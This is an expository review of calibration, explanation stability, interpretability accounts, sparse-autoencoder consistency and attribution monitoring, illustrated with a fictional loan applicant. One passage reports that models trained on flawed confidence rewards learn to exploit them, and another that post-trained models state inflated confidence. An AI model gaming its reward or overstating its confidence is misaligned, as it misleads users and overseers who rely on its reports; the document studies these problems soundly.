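The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved 9. The expected calibration error was 0.513. Because the model was overconfident in every bin, this error is the difference between its average forecast (0.617) and its success rate (0.103), and the choice of bins did not affect it. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem.

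The forecasts were still useful for making a shortlist of problems to try first. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who took an 80% forecast literally would therefore be badly misled.

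The ranking was only modestly informative, however. With the forecasts sorted into the five bins, their resolution was about 0.010 out of a possible 0.093. The nine successes are also not nine independent pieces of evidence, because one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three.

A model can also state such high confidence in nearly every answer that users can't tell which ones to doubt. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried, 118 of its 123 answers fell in the 90–100% bucket. A user who checked only the answers below 90% would have checked five and missed most of the mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. It was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly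 overconfident when the evidence was buried, a small example of calibration getting worse when conditions change.

### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after this second stage on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They read the confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. These are three of the six:

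| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 15.8 points, with 13.1 due to post-training itself and 2.7 due to the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. *BaseCal* (2026) notes that overconfidence appears both after instruction tuning and after training on human feedback.

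Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. They kept the question and answer the same but presented the answer either as the model's own or as the user's. The models' confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Calibration improved without retraining when the answer appeared as the user's. The result is also a reason to distrust a model's stated confidence, since who gave an answer has no bearing on whether it is true.

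#### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for both parts of this pattern. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to the actual text. If the model systematically gave too much probability to one class of statements, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. The paper reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning.

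Most tests of the finished model have no such penalty. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero. Guessing is therefore the better strategy, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. Humanity's Last Exam was one of them because its main score is accuracy, although calibration is also reported.

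They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper says 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

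This explains why models answer when they should abstain. It does not fully explain why they claim to be 98% sure, because stated confidence has no effect on the score in a test that grades only the answer. A more direct cause may be the reward models that developers use in post-training to imitate human preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that these reward models tend to favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

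Developers can reward honest confidence instead. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with a point for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence q:

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, and its average reward is then p². This closes the loophole of choosing a wrong answer and stating 0%, which earns nothing, whereas an honest 40% answer earns 0.16.

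If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, a model would still maximize its expected score on any given answer by stating its true confidence. But a model that was 50% sure of its answer would expect −0.19 points, so it would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong, state 0% confidence and score zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows on practical datasets that models learn to exploit confidence rewards with flaws of this general kind.

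## Interpretability, and why neither check measures it

If the lender's explanations are faithful as well as stable, and its probabilities are well calibrated, then by premise 4 the lender understands its model. Dana's case counts against this, because she could not learn from faithful attributions whether a debt ratio of 30% would have got her the loan. How much this matters depends on what it takes to understand a model, which researchers disagree about.

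### Four accounts of interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which people use to get further information from a model. He describes three levels of transparency: a person may be able to simulate the whole model, understand its separate parts, or understand its training algorithm.

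Lipton's sense of transparency is narrower than Bhatt and colleagues', for which exposing information about a model's behaviour is enough. If a lender publishes calibrated probabilities from a black-box model, the model becomes more transparent in their sense but not in Lipton's. Anyone who hears that a model passed a "transparency" check and takes the word in Lipton's sense will infer, without noticing, that the model is interpretable.

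Simulating a whole model is a demanding standard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it only to models that a person can reasonably inspect all at once, and so limits the depth of its decision trees. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 endpoints, but one of depth 20 can have over a million. A loan officer could trace Dana's path through the larger tree by answering 20 questions, but could not take in the whole tree. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly notes that nobody can work through a very large number of rules in their head, however simple each rule is.

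In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read. One of her arguments is against explaining a black box with a simpler model that imitates it. If the two models always agree, the lender can replace the black box with the simpler one, but if they agree only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. This argument has less force against attributions, which do not try to reproduce the model. Dana's 13 and 17 points can be exactly right and still leave most of the model undescribed.

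Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data are tables of meaningful features. Her best-known example predicts rearrest from three short rules about age, sex and prior offences, and is about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS score that US courts use. The Rashomon effect supports her argument, because if many models predict almost equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Her advice is harder to follow for a task like reading bank statements, where no readable model is nearly as accurate as a large language model.

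Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability less by what a model looks like than by what people can do with it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) sorts tests into three kinds:

- Application-grounded tests have experts do the real task, such as doctors making a diagnosis with the system's help.
- Human-grounded tests have people do a simplified task.
- Functionally-grounded tests use a formal measure as a proxy and involve no people.

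Stability scores are functionally grounded, meaning they use a proxy for interpretability instead of testing people. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), which develops a framework for explanation consistency, places its own work in this category. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such proxies but hold that an evaluation should match the claim it supports. By that standard, a claim that people understand a model needs evidence from people.

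*Explaining Explanations* (2018) summarizes their view that people need interpretability when the formulation of a problem is incomplete, which gives another reason to doubt the proxies. The lender trained its model to predict defaults, and that objective did not require the model to ignore sex or to read incomes in the right currency. If the lender could express everything it wanted as a score, it would have much less need to understand the model. Stability and calibration scores also measure only what someone thought to specify, so they are unlikely to catch problems nobody anticipated.

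The mechanistic account requires identifying the computation inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Closing it means finding the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour and confirming them by intervening on them. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) contrasts this with LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which it classes as correlational and approximate. The same paper cites work suggesting that several mechanisms may explain one behaviour equally well, so mechanistic findings are not automatically secure.

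These accounts can disagree about the same system. If researchers mapped every mechanism in a large network, it would count as understood on the mechanistic account, but no loan officer could read it as Rudin wants. If loan officers learned to predict the network's refusals from examples of past decisions, the network would do well on a human-grounded test even though its mechanism remained unknown. Stable explanations and calibrated probabilities are not enough to make a model interpretable on any of these accounts.

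### Passing without understanding, and understanding without passing

Any opaque neural network with calibrated outputs can pass both checks while remaining opaque. Suppose its developer averages the sizes of its attributions over many applicants and attaches that average to every decision as the explanation. The explanation is perfectly stable because it never changes, and the network's probabilities remain calibrated because adding the explanation does not change them.

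This explanation is less arbitrary than three made-up numbers. It comes from the network and would change if a tester replaced the network's weights with random ones, so it would also pass that test. But suppose half of the refused applicants have Dana's attributions (13 points for income, 17 for debt ratio, 0 for years employed) and half have Lena's (0, 0 and 30). Every letter would list 15 points for years employed, 8.5 for debt ratio and 6.5 for income. Dana would be told that the main reason for her refusal was her years employed, which are exactly typical. A loan officer would know roughly which inputs matter across all applicants, but would be no closer to knowing what the network will do with the next applicant.

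Now take a model that consists of two lines:

1. If income is below $40,000, output 1 and refuse.
2. Otherwise, output 0 and approve.

Suppose a credit model outputs 1 for applicants who earn less than $40,000 and 0 for everyone else. Anyone can read the whole model and predict every decision, but its outputs are badly calibrated as probabilities of default. If 2,000 of 10,000 applicants earn less than $40,000 and 30% of them default, while 5% of the rest do, the expected calibration error is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 5 = 18 percentage points. Its explanations also change abruptly at the threshold. Compared with a typical income of $50,000, an income of $39,990 gets an attribution of 1 and an income of $40,010 gets 0. With income measured in tens of thousands of dollars, the two applicants are 0.002 apart, so the local Lipschitz ratio is 500.

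A rule like the earlier one, which judged new workers on their income and established workers on their debts, can change its reasons abruptly while its decision stays the same, yet it is hardly more difficult to read. Defenders of the stability check can object that a fair test would exclude the pair because the model's decision changed, but that objection does not cover this kind of rule.

The lender could also repair the calibration of the simple income rule by replacing its outputs with 30% and 5%. That would make it more useful but no easier to understand. All four combinations are possible:

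| | Passes both checks | Fails both checks |
|---|---|---|
| A person can read the whole model | A calibrated weighted sum of three inputs | The two-line income rule |
| Nobody can | A calibrated network with its average attribution | An overconfident network with unstable LIME explanations |

These examples show that the properties are logically independent. Models that pass the checks might be easier to understand on average, but finding out would require tests with people.

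### How often a model is wrong, and why

A calibration score depends only on a list of probabilities and a list of outcomes, not on how the model arrived at the probabilities. Suppose one model estimates Dana's risk from her debt ratio, and another from the brand of phone she used to apply. If the two models' probabilities match for every applicant, the models have the same calibration error, Brier score and resolution.

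Even a large calibration error doesn't show what caused it. In the earlier table of 1,000 applicants, the model gave one group an average risk of 48%, but 58% of them defaulted. A recession could have caused the extra defaults. The model might lack an important input, such as whether a job contract is temporary, or the software might have read some monthly incomes as weekly ones. Each cause needs a different repair, but recalibration would only raise the average prediction from 48% to 58%, leaving the cause in place.

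### Attributing the uncertainty to features

Some researchers try to supply the missing "why" by attributing the uncertainty itself. An uncertainty attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributes to the model's uncertainty about one prediction. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, test a method by Bley and colleagues, which explains the prediction of each model in an ensemble and measures how much each input's attribution varies:

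uᵢ = variance of φᵢ across the models

Recall the five models that put Dana's risk at 15%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 65%. If all five give the typical applicant 10%, their attributions might be as follows:

| Dana's predicted risk | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11 | −6 |
| 25% | 12 | 3 |
| 40% | 13 | 17 |
| 55% | 14 | 31 |
| 65% | 15 | 40 |
| Variance across models | 2 | 290 |

The models agree about Dana's income but disagree about her debt ratio. If the lender knew this, it could collect more records of applicants with high debt ratios or ask Dana for details of her debts.

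The two variances add up to 292, but the variance of the prediction is 340. The other 48 comes from the two attributions rising together, which the method leaves out. Suppose instead that half the models attribute 30 points to income and none to debt, and the other half do the opposite. Every model gives Dana 40%, so the ensemble's prediction for her has no uncertainty. But each input's attribution has a variance of 225, so the method would report two large sources of uncertainty. Correlated inputs can produce this pattern.

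#### What the tests found

Schiller and colleagues evaluated the method on a wine-quality dataset with 11 features and on images of handwritten digits, using 100 test cases from each of five splits of the data. To imitate an ensemble, they ran one network many times while randomly switching off some of its neurons or connections. These are some of the wine results, for the version that switches off neurons:

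| Explainer | Relative input stability (lower is better) | Repeatability, cosine | Repeatability, rank | Rank improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 25.9 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 0.964 | 0.005 | −0.50 |
| LIME | 510.4 | 0.947 | 0.128 | −2.01 |

The last column comes from a test that should make an input more uncertain. The researchers moved one feature to four standard deviations above its average and checked whether it rose in the ranking of uncertain features:

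rank improvement = (old rank − new rank) / old rank

Moving from fifth place to first scores 0.8. Shuffling 11 features at random would average about −0.65, so SHAP did little better than chance.

SHAP nevertheless had the best stability score, although repeated runs on the same wine ranked the features in practically unrelated orders. The likely reason is that SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly over the features. Its complexity score, which measures this evenness, was 2.378, and the maximum for 11 features is ln 11 ≈ 2.398. Such an explanation is almost constant, so the cosine is high and the changes are small, but tiny random differences decide the order. Schiller and colleagues had predicted that SHAP and LIME would do badly because their sampling noise adds variance unrelated to the network's uncertainty. The stability score did not reveal this problem in SHAP. Schiller and colleagues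 also warn that a few extreme cases dominate average stability scores.

On the digits, every method had a rank repeatability of 1.000 but a negative rank improvement, between −0.14 and −0.44, after the researchers inverted patches of the image. The formula gives falls in rank much more weight than rises. A pixel that drops from 2nd to 20th place scores −9, and one that makes the opposite move scores 0.9. A random shuffle of 784 pixels would average about −2.6. A slightly negative average therefore does not show that most altered pixels fell, or that the explanations were repeatable but wrong.

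Schiller and colleagues also compared rank improvement with their own new measure, which checks the attributions against a mathematical approximation. Both measures are meant to test whether uncertainty is attributed to the right features, but their scores were almost uncorrelated. The researchers take this to mean that the measures capture different aspects of the property. It could equally mean that at least one of the measures does not capture the property.

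Integrated Gradients did well on most of the wine tests, so attributing uncertainty may be a practical way to decide what data to collect. But the result is still a feature attribution, so it can show the lender that the models disagree about Dana's debt ratio, not how any of them uses that ratio.

### Whether people can predict the model

A direct way to test understanding is to ask people what the model will do, with and without the explanation:

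gain = share of outputs predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

If loan officers correctly predict 62% of the model's decisions without explanations and 71% with them, the gain is 9 percentage points. The tester should also report how often a fixed guess would be right. If the model approves 70% of applicants, always guessing "approved" is right 70% of the time, only 1 percentage point less than the officers score with explanations.

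Attributions can make this test too easy. Dana's attributions of 13 and 17 points add up to 30, so anyone who knows that the typical applicant gets 10% can correctly predict the model's output of 40% just by adding. One solution is to show explanations only while people are learning about the model, then test them on new cases without explanations. Another is to ask what the model would do if Dana's debt ratio were 30%. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of human-centred research, lists both forward simulation, in which people predict an output, and counterfactual simulation, which concerns changes to the input, as human-grounded tests.

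Hase and Bansal used both kinds of test in 2020 to compare five explanation methods on text and tabular data. LIME helped people predict a model's decisions on tabular data, and a method based on similar past cases helped them answer counterfactual questions. The other comparisons showed no clear benefit. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. For this reason, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, recommends measuring perceived and actual understanding separately. Agreeing with "I understand the admission algorithm" on a questionnaire is evidence only of perceived understanding.

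The most informative experiments are those by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), who recruited 3,800 people for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants saw a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments from either two or eight features. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its estimates. For each new apartment, participants guessed what the model would say, which gave a simulation error:

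simulation error = | model's estimate − participant's guess of that estimate |

Participants saw models that behaved identically, so any difference came from the presentation. People who saw the formula with two features were the best at predicting the model's estimates, but they were no more inclined to follow those estimates when doing so would have helped. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information.

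This result is awkward for every account of interpretability, including the working definition used here, which calls a model interpretable if a person can predict, check or correct it. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a loan officer may be able to predict exactly what the two-line income rule will do and still fail to notice that it has refused a wealthy retiree with no income.

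Readable models can help with simpler tasks. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes a user study in which people understood decisions faster and more accurately from independent if-then rules than from rules they had to read in order. Both formats were readable in Lipton's sense, so readability alone did not determine how well people understood them.

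Explanations of image networks have had mixed results. In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues asked about 1,150 participants to study heat maps of how a network classified images, then predict its answers on new ones. The heat maps helped when the network told huskies from wolves partly by the background, and when it classified leaves, but not with a harder set of ImageNet photographs. Scores on standard faithfulness metrics poorly predicted which heat maps helped. This counts directly against premise 4, because even heat maps that scored well did not reliably teach people how the network behaved.

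Technical checks are still useful preparation for studies that test understanding. Stumpf and colleagues sensibly recommend checking fidelity and stability first, so that researchers do not ask people to learn from a mathematically unsound explanation.

### Whether explanations reveal a planted cue

Another test is to give the model a known fault. The lender could add a meaningless form number to its training data and arrange for most defaulters to have numbers ending in 7. It would then change only the last digit and watch the output to confirm that the model uses it. It would also train a second model with the form numbers shuffled, then ask people to use the explanations to decide which model had the fault.

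The second model is needed to measure false alarms, because someone who always reported a fault would detect every faulty model but also wrongly flag every sound one.

Adebayo and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on image networks in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added artificial signals, such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to medical X-rays and dog photographs, and trained networks that demonstrably relied on those signals. They tested feature attributions, concept-based explanations, and methods that identify the most influential training examples.

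The methods were ineffective when the user did not know what signal to look for, particularly when the signal was hard to see, like the blur. A heat map can show that a region mattered, but it has no obvious way to show that blur was the reason. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a signal that the network did not use.

How well explanations work depends heavily on what the auditor already suspects. If an auditor already suspects the form number, its attribution is a reasonable place to start, although changing the number and rerunning the model is more direct. Explanations performed worst when nobody suspected anything, which is usually when an auditor needs them most. Users can also fail to act on what explanations show. In an earlier study, from 2020, Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions could reveal a network's reliance on a false background, but participants mostly used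 the model's predictions, not the attributions, to judge whether it was defective.

Neither check would replace this test. An explanation can be perfectly stable without ever mentioning the form number. The model's probabilities can also be well calibrated on any data where the planted pattern still holds, because the digit predicts default there.

### Explanations of a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability can run into these problems too, even though it examines the model directly. Its tools also produce explanations, and researchers have started to score those for consistency.

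One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to break down a larger model's internal activations into parts that people can label. It approximates an activation vector h as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is an internal feature, such as one that responds to percentage signs, and most of the strengths z are zero at any moment. "Feature" here means a pattern inside the network, whereas in an attribution it means an input.

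If the features belong to the model, retraining the autoencoder from a different random seed should find them again. This tests repeatability, because the model stays the same and only the explainer is retrained. The features come out in a different order each time, so researchers first match each one to its closest counterpart by cosine similarity.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared if two separate comparisons matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) instead averaged the cosines over all pairs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared with a cosine of at least 0.7.

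| Source | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Shared features | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Shared features | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | A language model | Average cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Average rate of reappearance | About 75% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. If half the features match with a cosine similarity of 0.95 and half with 0.65, the average is 0.80 but only 50% pass the threshold. The studies also used different models and autoencoder sizes, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders shared fewer features. The studies do conflict on TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of active features. Song and colleagues recommend them as the more consistent type, but Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than an older type.

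#### The case for consistent features

Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be an essential criterion. Without it, researchers have to relabel features after every training run and cannot replicate findings about features that do not reappear. In their tests on artificial data with 16 known features, agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery of the true features. The features learned by TopK autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for standard autoencoders.

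They support this with a theorem. If two autoencoders reconstruct the data perfectly with exactly k active features each, and different combinations of features never produce the same activations, then both have found the same features, up to order and scale. The theorem assumes that the data include a special set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For the artificial data, with k = 3 and d = 16, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples, though the experiment succeeded with 50,000. For an autoencoder like those of Gerasimov and colleagues, with k = 64 and d = 16,384, the number has more than 360 digits. Real autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the theorem does not guarantee much about them.

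#### When inconsistency is harmless

A feature that fails to reappear in another run may still describe something real. Suppose two runs each produce three features at right angles to each other. The first run produces (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second produces (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine between features from different runs is 2/3, so a threshold of 0.7 counts no shared features. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space and can reconstruct exactly the same activations.

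Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The features that almost never reappeared still occupied similar regions of the activation space in every run. Removing them also did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable features, even though the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often.

Inconsistent features can still look meaningful. In one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. Its nearest counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of longer words. An auditor who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the first feature.

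#### When convincing features are not evidence

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and tested how many of them four types of autoencoder recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reconstructed 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features that all four found were mostly the common ones.

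The researchers then froze parts of the autoencoders at random values and trained the rest on real language models. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. The interpretability scores come from single training runs, but such a small gap is weak evidence that an autoencoder has discovered the model's own features.

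Checking consistency across seeds would detect the most extreme of these baselines, in which every direction stays random. For an autoencoder with 73,728 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, a typical feature's best match in another run would have a cosine of only about 0.1. Song and colleagues' criterion therefore detects something that the usual scores miss.

It does so only if the runs are independent, because with the same seed the frozen directions would be identical and the consistency perfect. Paulo and Belrose report that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, used one seed for all of them, so an earlier finding that features matched across a model's layers may partly reflect the autoencoders' common starting point.

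Good labels are weak evidence too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, although a random model has learned nothing. *SAEBench* (2025) found that autoencoders from trained models usually did much better on tests that compare features with known concepts, but only slightly better on automated interpretability.

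A conclusion about a model can also be more repeatable than the features behind it. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations and found that features from different autoencoder runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. But its measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across separately trained networks. A researcher who claims that a small part of a network drives its output can test this better by repeating the intervention than by counting how many features reappear.

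## The checks in audits, monitoring and law

Consistency scores are a natural choice for monitoring a deployed model because software can compare explanations overnight, while studies of whether people can predict the model's outputs take too long for a lender to run every week. Explanations used for monitoring can also meet a lower standard than premise 2 requires. A sudden change in the attributions can be a useful warning even if nobody knows whether the attributions are faithful.

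### Attribution monitoring

A basic attribution monitor works in four steps:

1. Store the attributions for each prediction, or for a random sample.
2. Choose a reference, such as the training data or the model's first month in service.
3. Summarize each feature's recent attributions and compare them with the reference.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, describe the version that Google offers on its cloud platform. It compares the average size of each feature's attributions:

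Dⱼ = | average of |φⱼ| now − average of |φⱼ| in the reference |

Suppose the debt ratio normally moves an applicant's risk up or down by an average of 8 points. Then the credit bureau's data feed fails, and the lender's software fills in the typical value of 20% for everyone. Every attribution for the debt ratio drops to zero, so D is 8 points and the alarm goes off. The lender learns of the fault months before the first affected borrower could default.

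Google had a similar case in October 2019. A monitoring service alerted Claudiu Gruia, an engineer who worked on recommendation models, that one feature had lost importance. Another team produced that feature, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing for many inputs. The model's accuracy had dropped sharply. Gruia retrained the model, which then relied on two other features instead, and its quality recovered. This is Google's own account of one success, and it includes no accuracy figures or count of false alarms.

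AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a similar alarm in Amazon's SageMaker service, but AWS says it plans no new features for that monitoring product.

With a fixed reference, ordinary trends can look like faults. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, instead compare each period's median attribution with a forecast from earlier periods. They divide the forecast error by the typical spread of the medians to get a surprise r, and compute

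consistency index = 1 − average of r² / (τ² + r²)

where τ sets the sensitivity. If τ is 1, a surprise of 1 costs 0.5 and a surprise of 3 costs 0.9. The weakness is that a slow failure can pass for a trend, because the forecast adapts to it.

In the simulation, the attributions shifted repeatedly while the AUC stayed at 0.93 or above. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An alarm triggered by shifting attributions can therefore go off while the model is still working well.

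### Finding the cause of an alarm

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that drift tests often show that data have changed but not whether the cause is an internal fault, such as a parsing error, or an outside change, such as a change of season. Poorly explained alerts also contribute to alert fatigue, where staff start to ignore alerts. The review describes a method by Leest and colleagues that maps the causal links between the environment and the parts of the system, then traces a change back through those links.

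The lender can do something simpler. It can keep a few hundred old applications and run them through the current model and explainer every night:

| Cause of the alarm | Old applications, run again | This week's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A broken data feed | Same outputs, same attributions | One input goes missing or is identical for everyone |
| A different mix of applicants | Same outputs, same attributions | Several inputs shift, but the values are plausible |
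| An unannounced model update | Different outputs | May look normal |
| A new explainer version or setting | Same outputs, different attributions | May look normal |

If the explainer samples at random, the lender should first fix the seed or average several runs. The third row matters most to a lender that rents its model from a vendor, because the lender may have no other way to notice a model update.

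### What a silent monitor can miss

An attribution depends only on the model and its inputs. So if a recession makes the same kinds of applicants default more often, the attributions stay the same, and no attribution monitor can detect the rise in defaults.

Monitoring attributions can also miss a change in the inputs. Taly and Sato describe a task in which the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and a model that copies the first input. The model was always right in training, where the second input was always 0, but is always wrong in service, where the second input is always 1. The attributions do not change, because the model ignores the second input. Taly and Sato recommend monitoring the inputs as well, which would catch this failure but not the recession.

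Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested such failures by adding noise to the inputs of trained models. On one artificial dataset, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.846, yet SHAP ranked the same five features highest in the same order. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, they altered age and race and recorded the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model had flagged:

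| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.8% | 70.4% |
| Privileged | 10.2% | 36.2% |

SHAP's top features stayed largely the same. This result supports Zafar and colleagues' conclusion that stable explanations are a poor proxy for fairness, although both groups fared much worse and the privileged group's rate rose more in proportion. The study compared only which features ranked highest and in what order, so a monitor that also compared attribution sizes might have detected a change.

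Researchers have proposed an alarm that goes off if any of several signals changes. It went off in all 22 of their tests, including one where the AUC fell only from 87.00% to 86.99%. Every test included drift, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and the researchers acknowledge the risk of alert fatigue. One signal comes from a decision tree that they refit to the new data, so it can change when the data do, even if the deployed model treats every applicant as before.

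Another signal estimates the model's performance from its own probabilities, which works only if those probabilities are calibrated. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk each, the method predicts 100 defaults, even in a recession that produces 200. Because the method assumes calibration, the lender cannot use it to detect a loss of calibration.

#### Warning that coverage is about to fail

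In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) connect the two checks by asking whether attributions change before conformal prediction sets start to miss the right answer too often. Their models classify graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, such as accounts joined by payments.

A model may be able to recognise a class from either of two patterns. If the first pattern fades, the model relies on the second. The attributions shift immediately, but the predictions stay correct until the second pattern also fades. The warning time is the period between the shift in attributions and the fading of the second pattern.

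Their main monitor tracks how much importance remains on the kinds of edge that used to matter. They wrote down their predictions in advance and ran each kind of change 30 times:

| Change | Median warning before coverage failed |
|---|---|
| First pattern thins out | 9 steps |
| First pattern's nodes disappear | 13 steps |
| Those nodes disappear while irrelevant ones join | 8 steps |
| First pattern is rewired through new nodes | None (14 steps late) |
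| Both patterns collapse at once | None (1 step late) |
| Irrelevant nodes join | No alarm, as intended |
| Background connections multiply | No alarm, though coverage failed in every run |

The last row is the most worrying, because the monitor raised no alarm in any of the 30 runs while the prediction sets lost their guarantee. A second monitor, which tracks how importance is distributed over the kinds of edge, detected this failure and warned of the rewiring in advance, but the researchers added it after the first monitor had failed on the rewiring test.

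The warning also depends on the model having a second pattern to fall back on. Of the 30 models, 18 could still classify well without the first pattern, and for these the warning came a median of 29 steps early when nodes disappeared. For the other 12, it typically came 3.5 steps late.

Monitors that used only the graph's structure did about as well. With thresholds that produced no false alarms on the harmless change, the best of them gave a median of 8 steps' warning, compared with 3 for the main attribution monitor. At the default threshold, however, it raised an alarm in 87% of the harmless runs. The model's own uncertainty gave no early warning at any threshold. Szandala and Raczkowski reasonably treat structural and attribution monitors as complements.

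### Composite trust scores

An auditor with several scores may want to combine them into one. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, do this with a Trust Score:

T = αR + βF, where α + β = 1

R is robustness, which is 1 minus the average difference between an input's explanation and those of noisy copies of the input. F is fidelity, which is meant to show whether the features the explanation ranks highest drive the prediction. Both weights are 0.5 by default.

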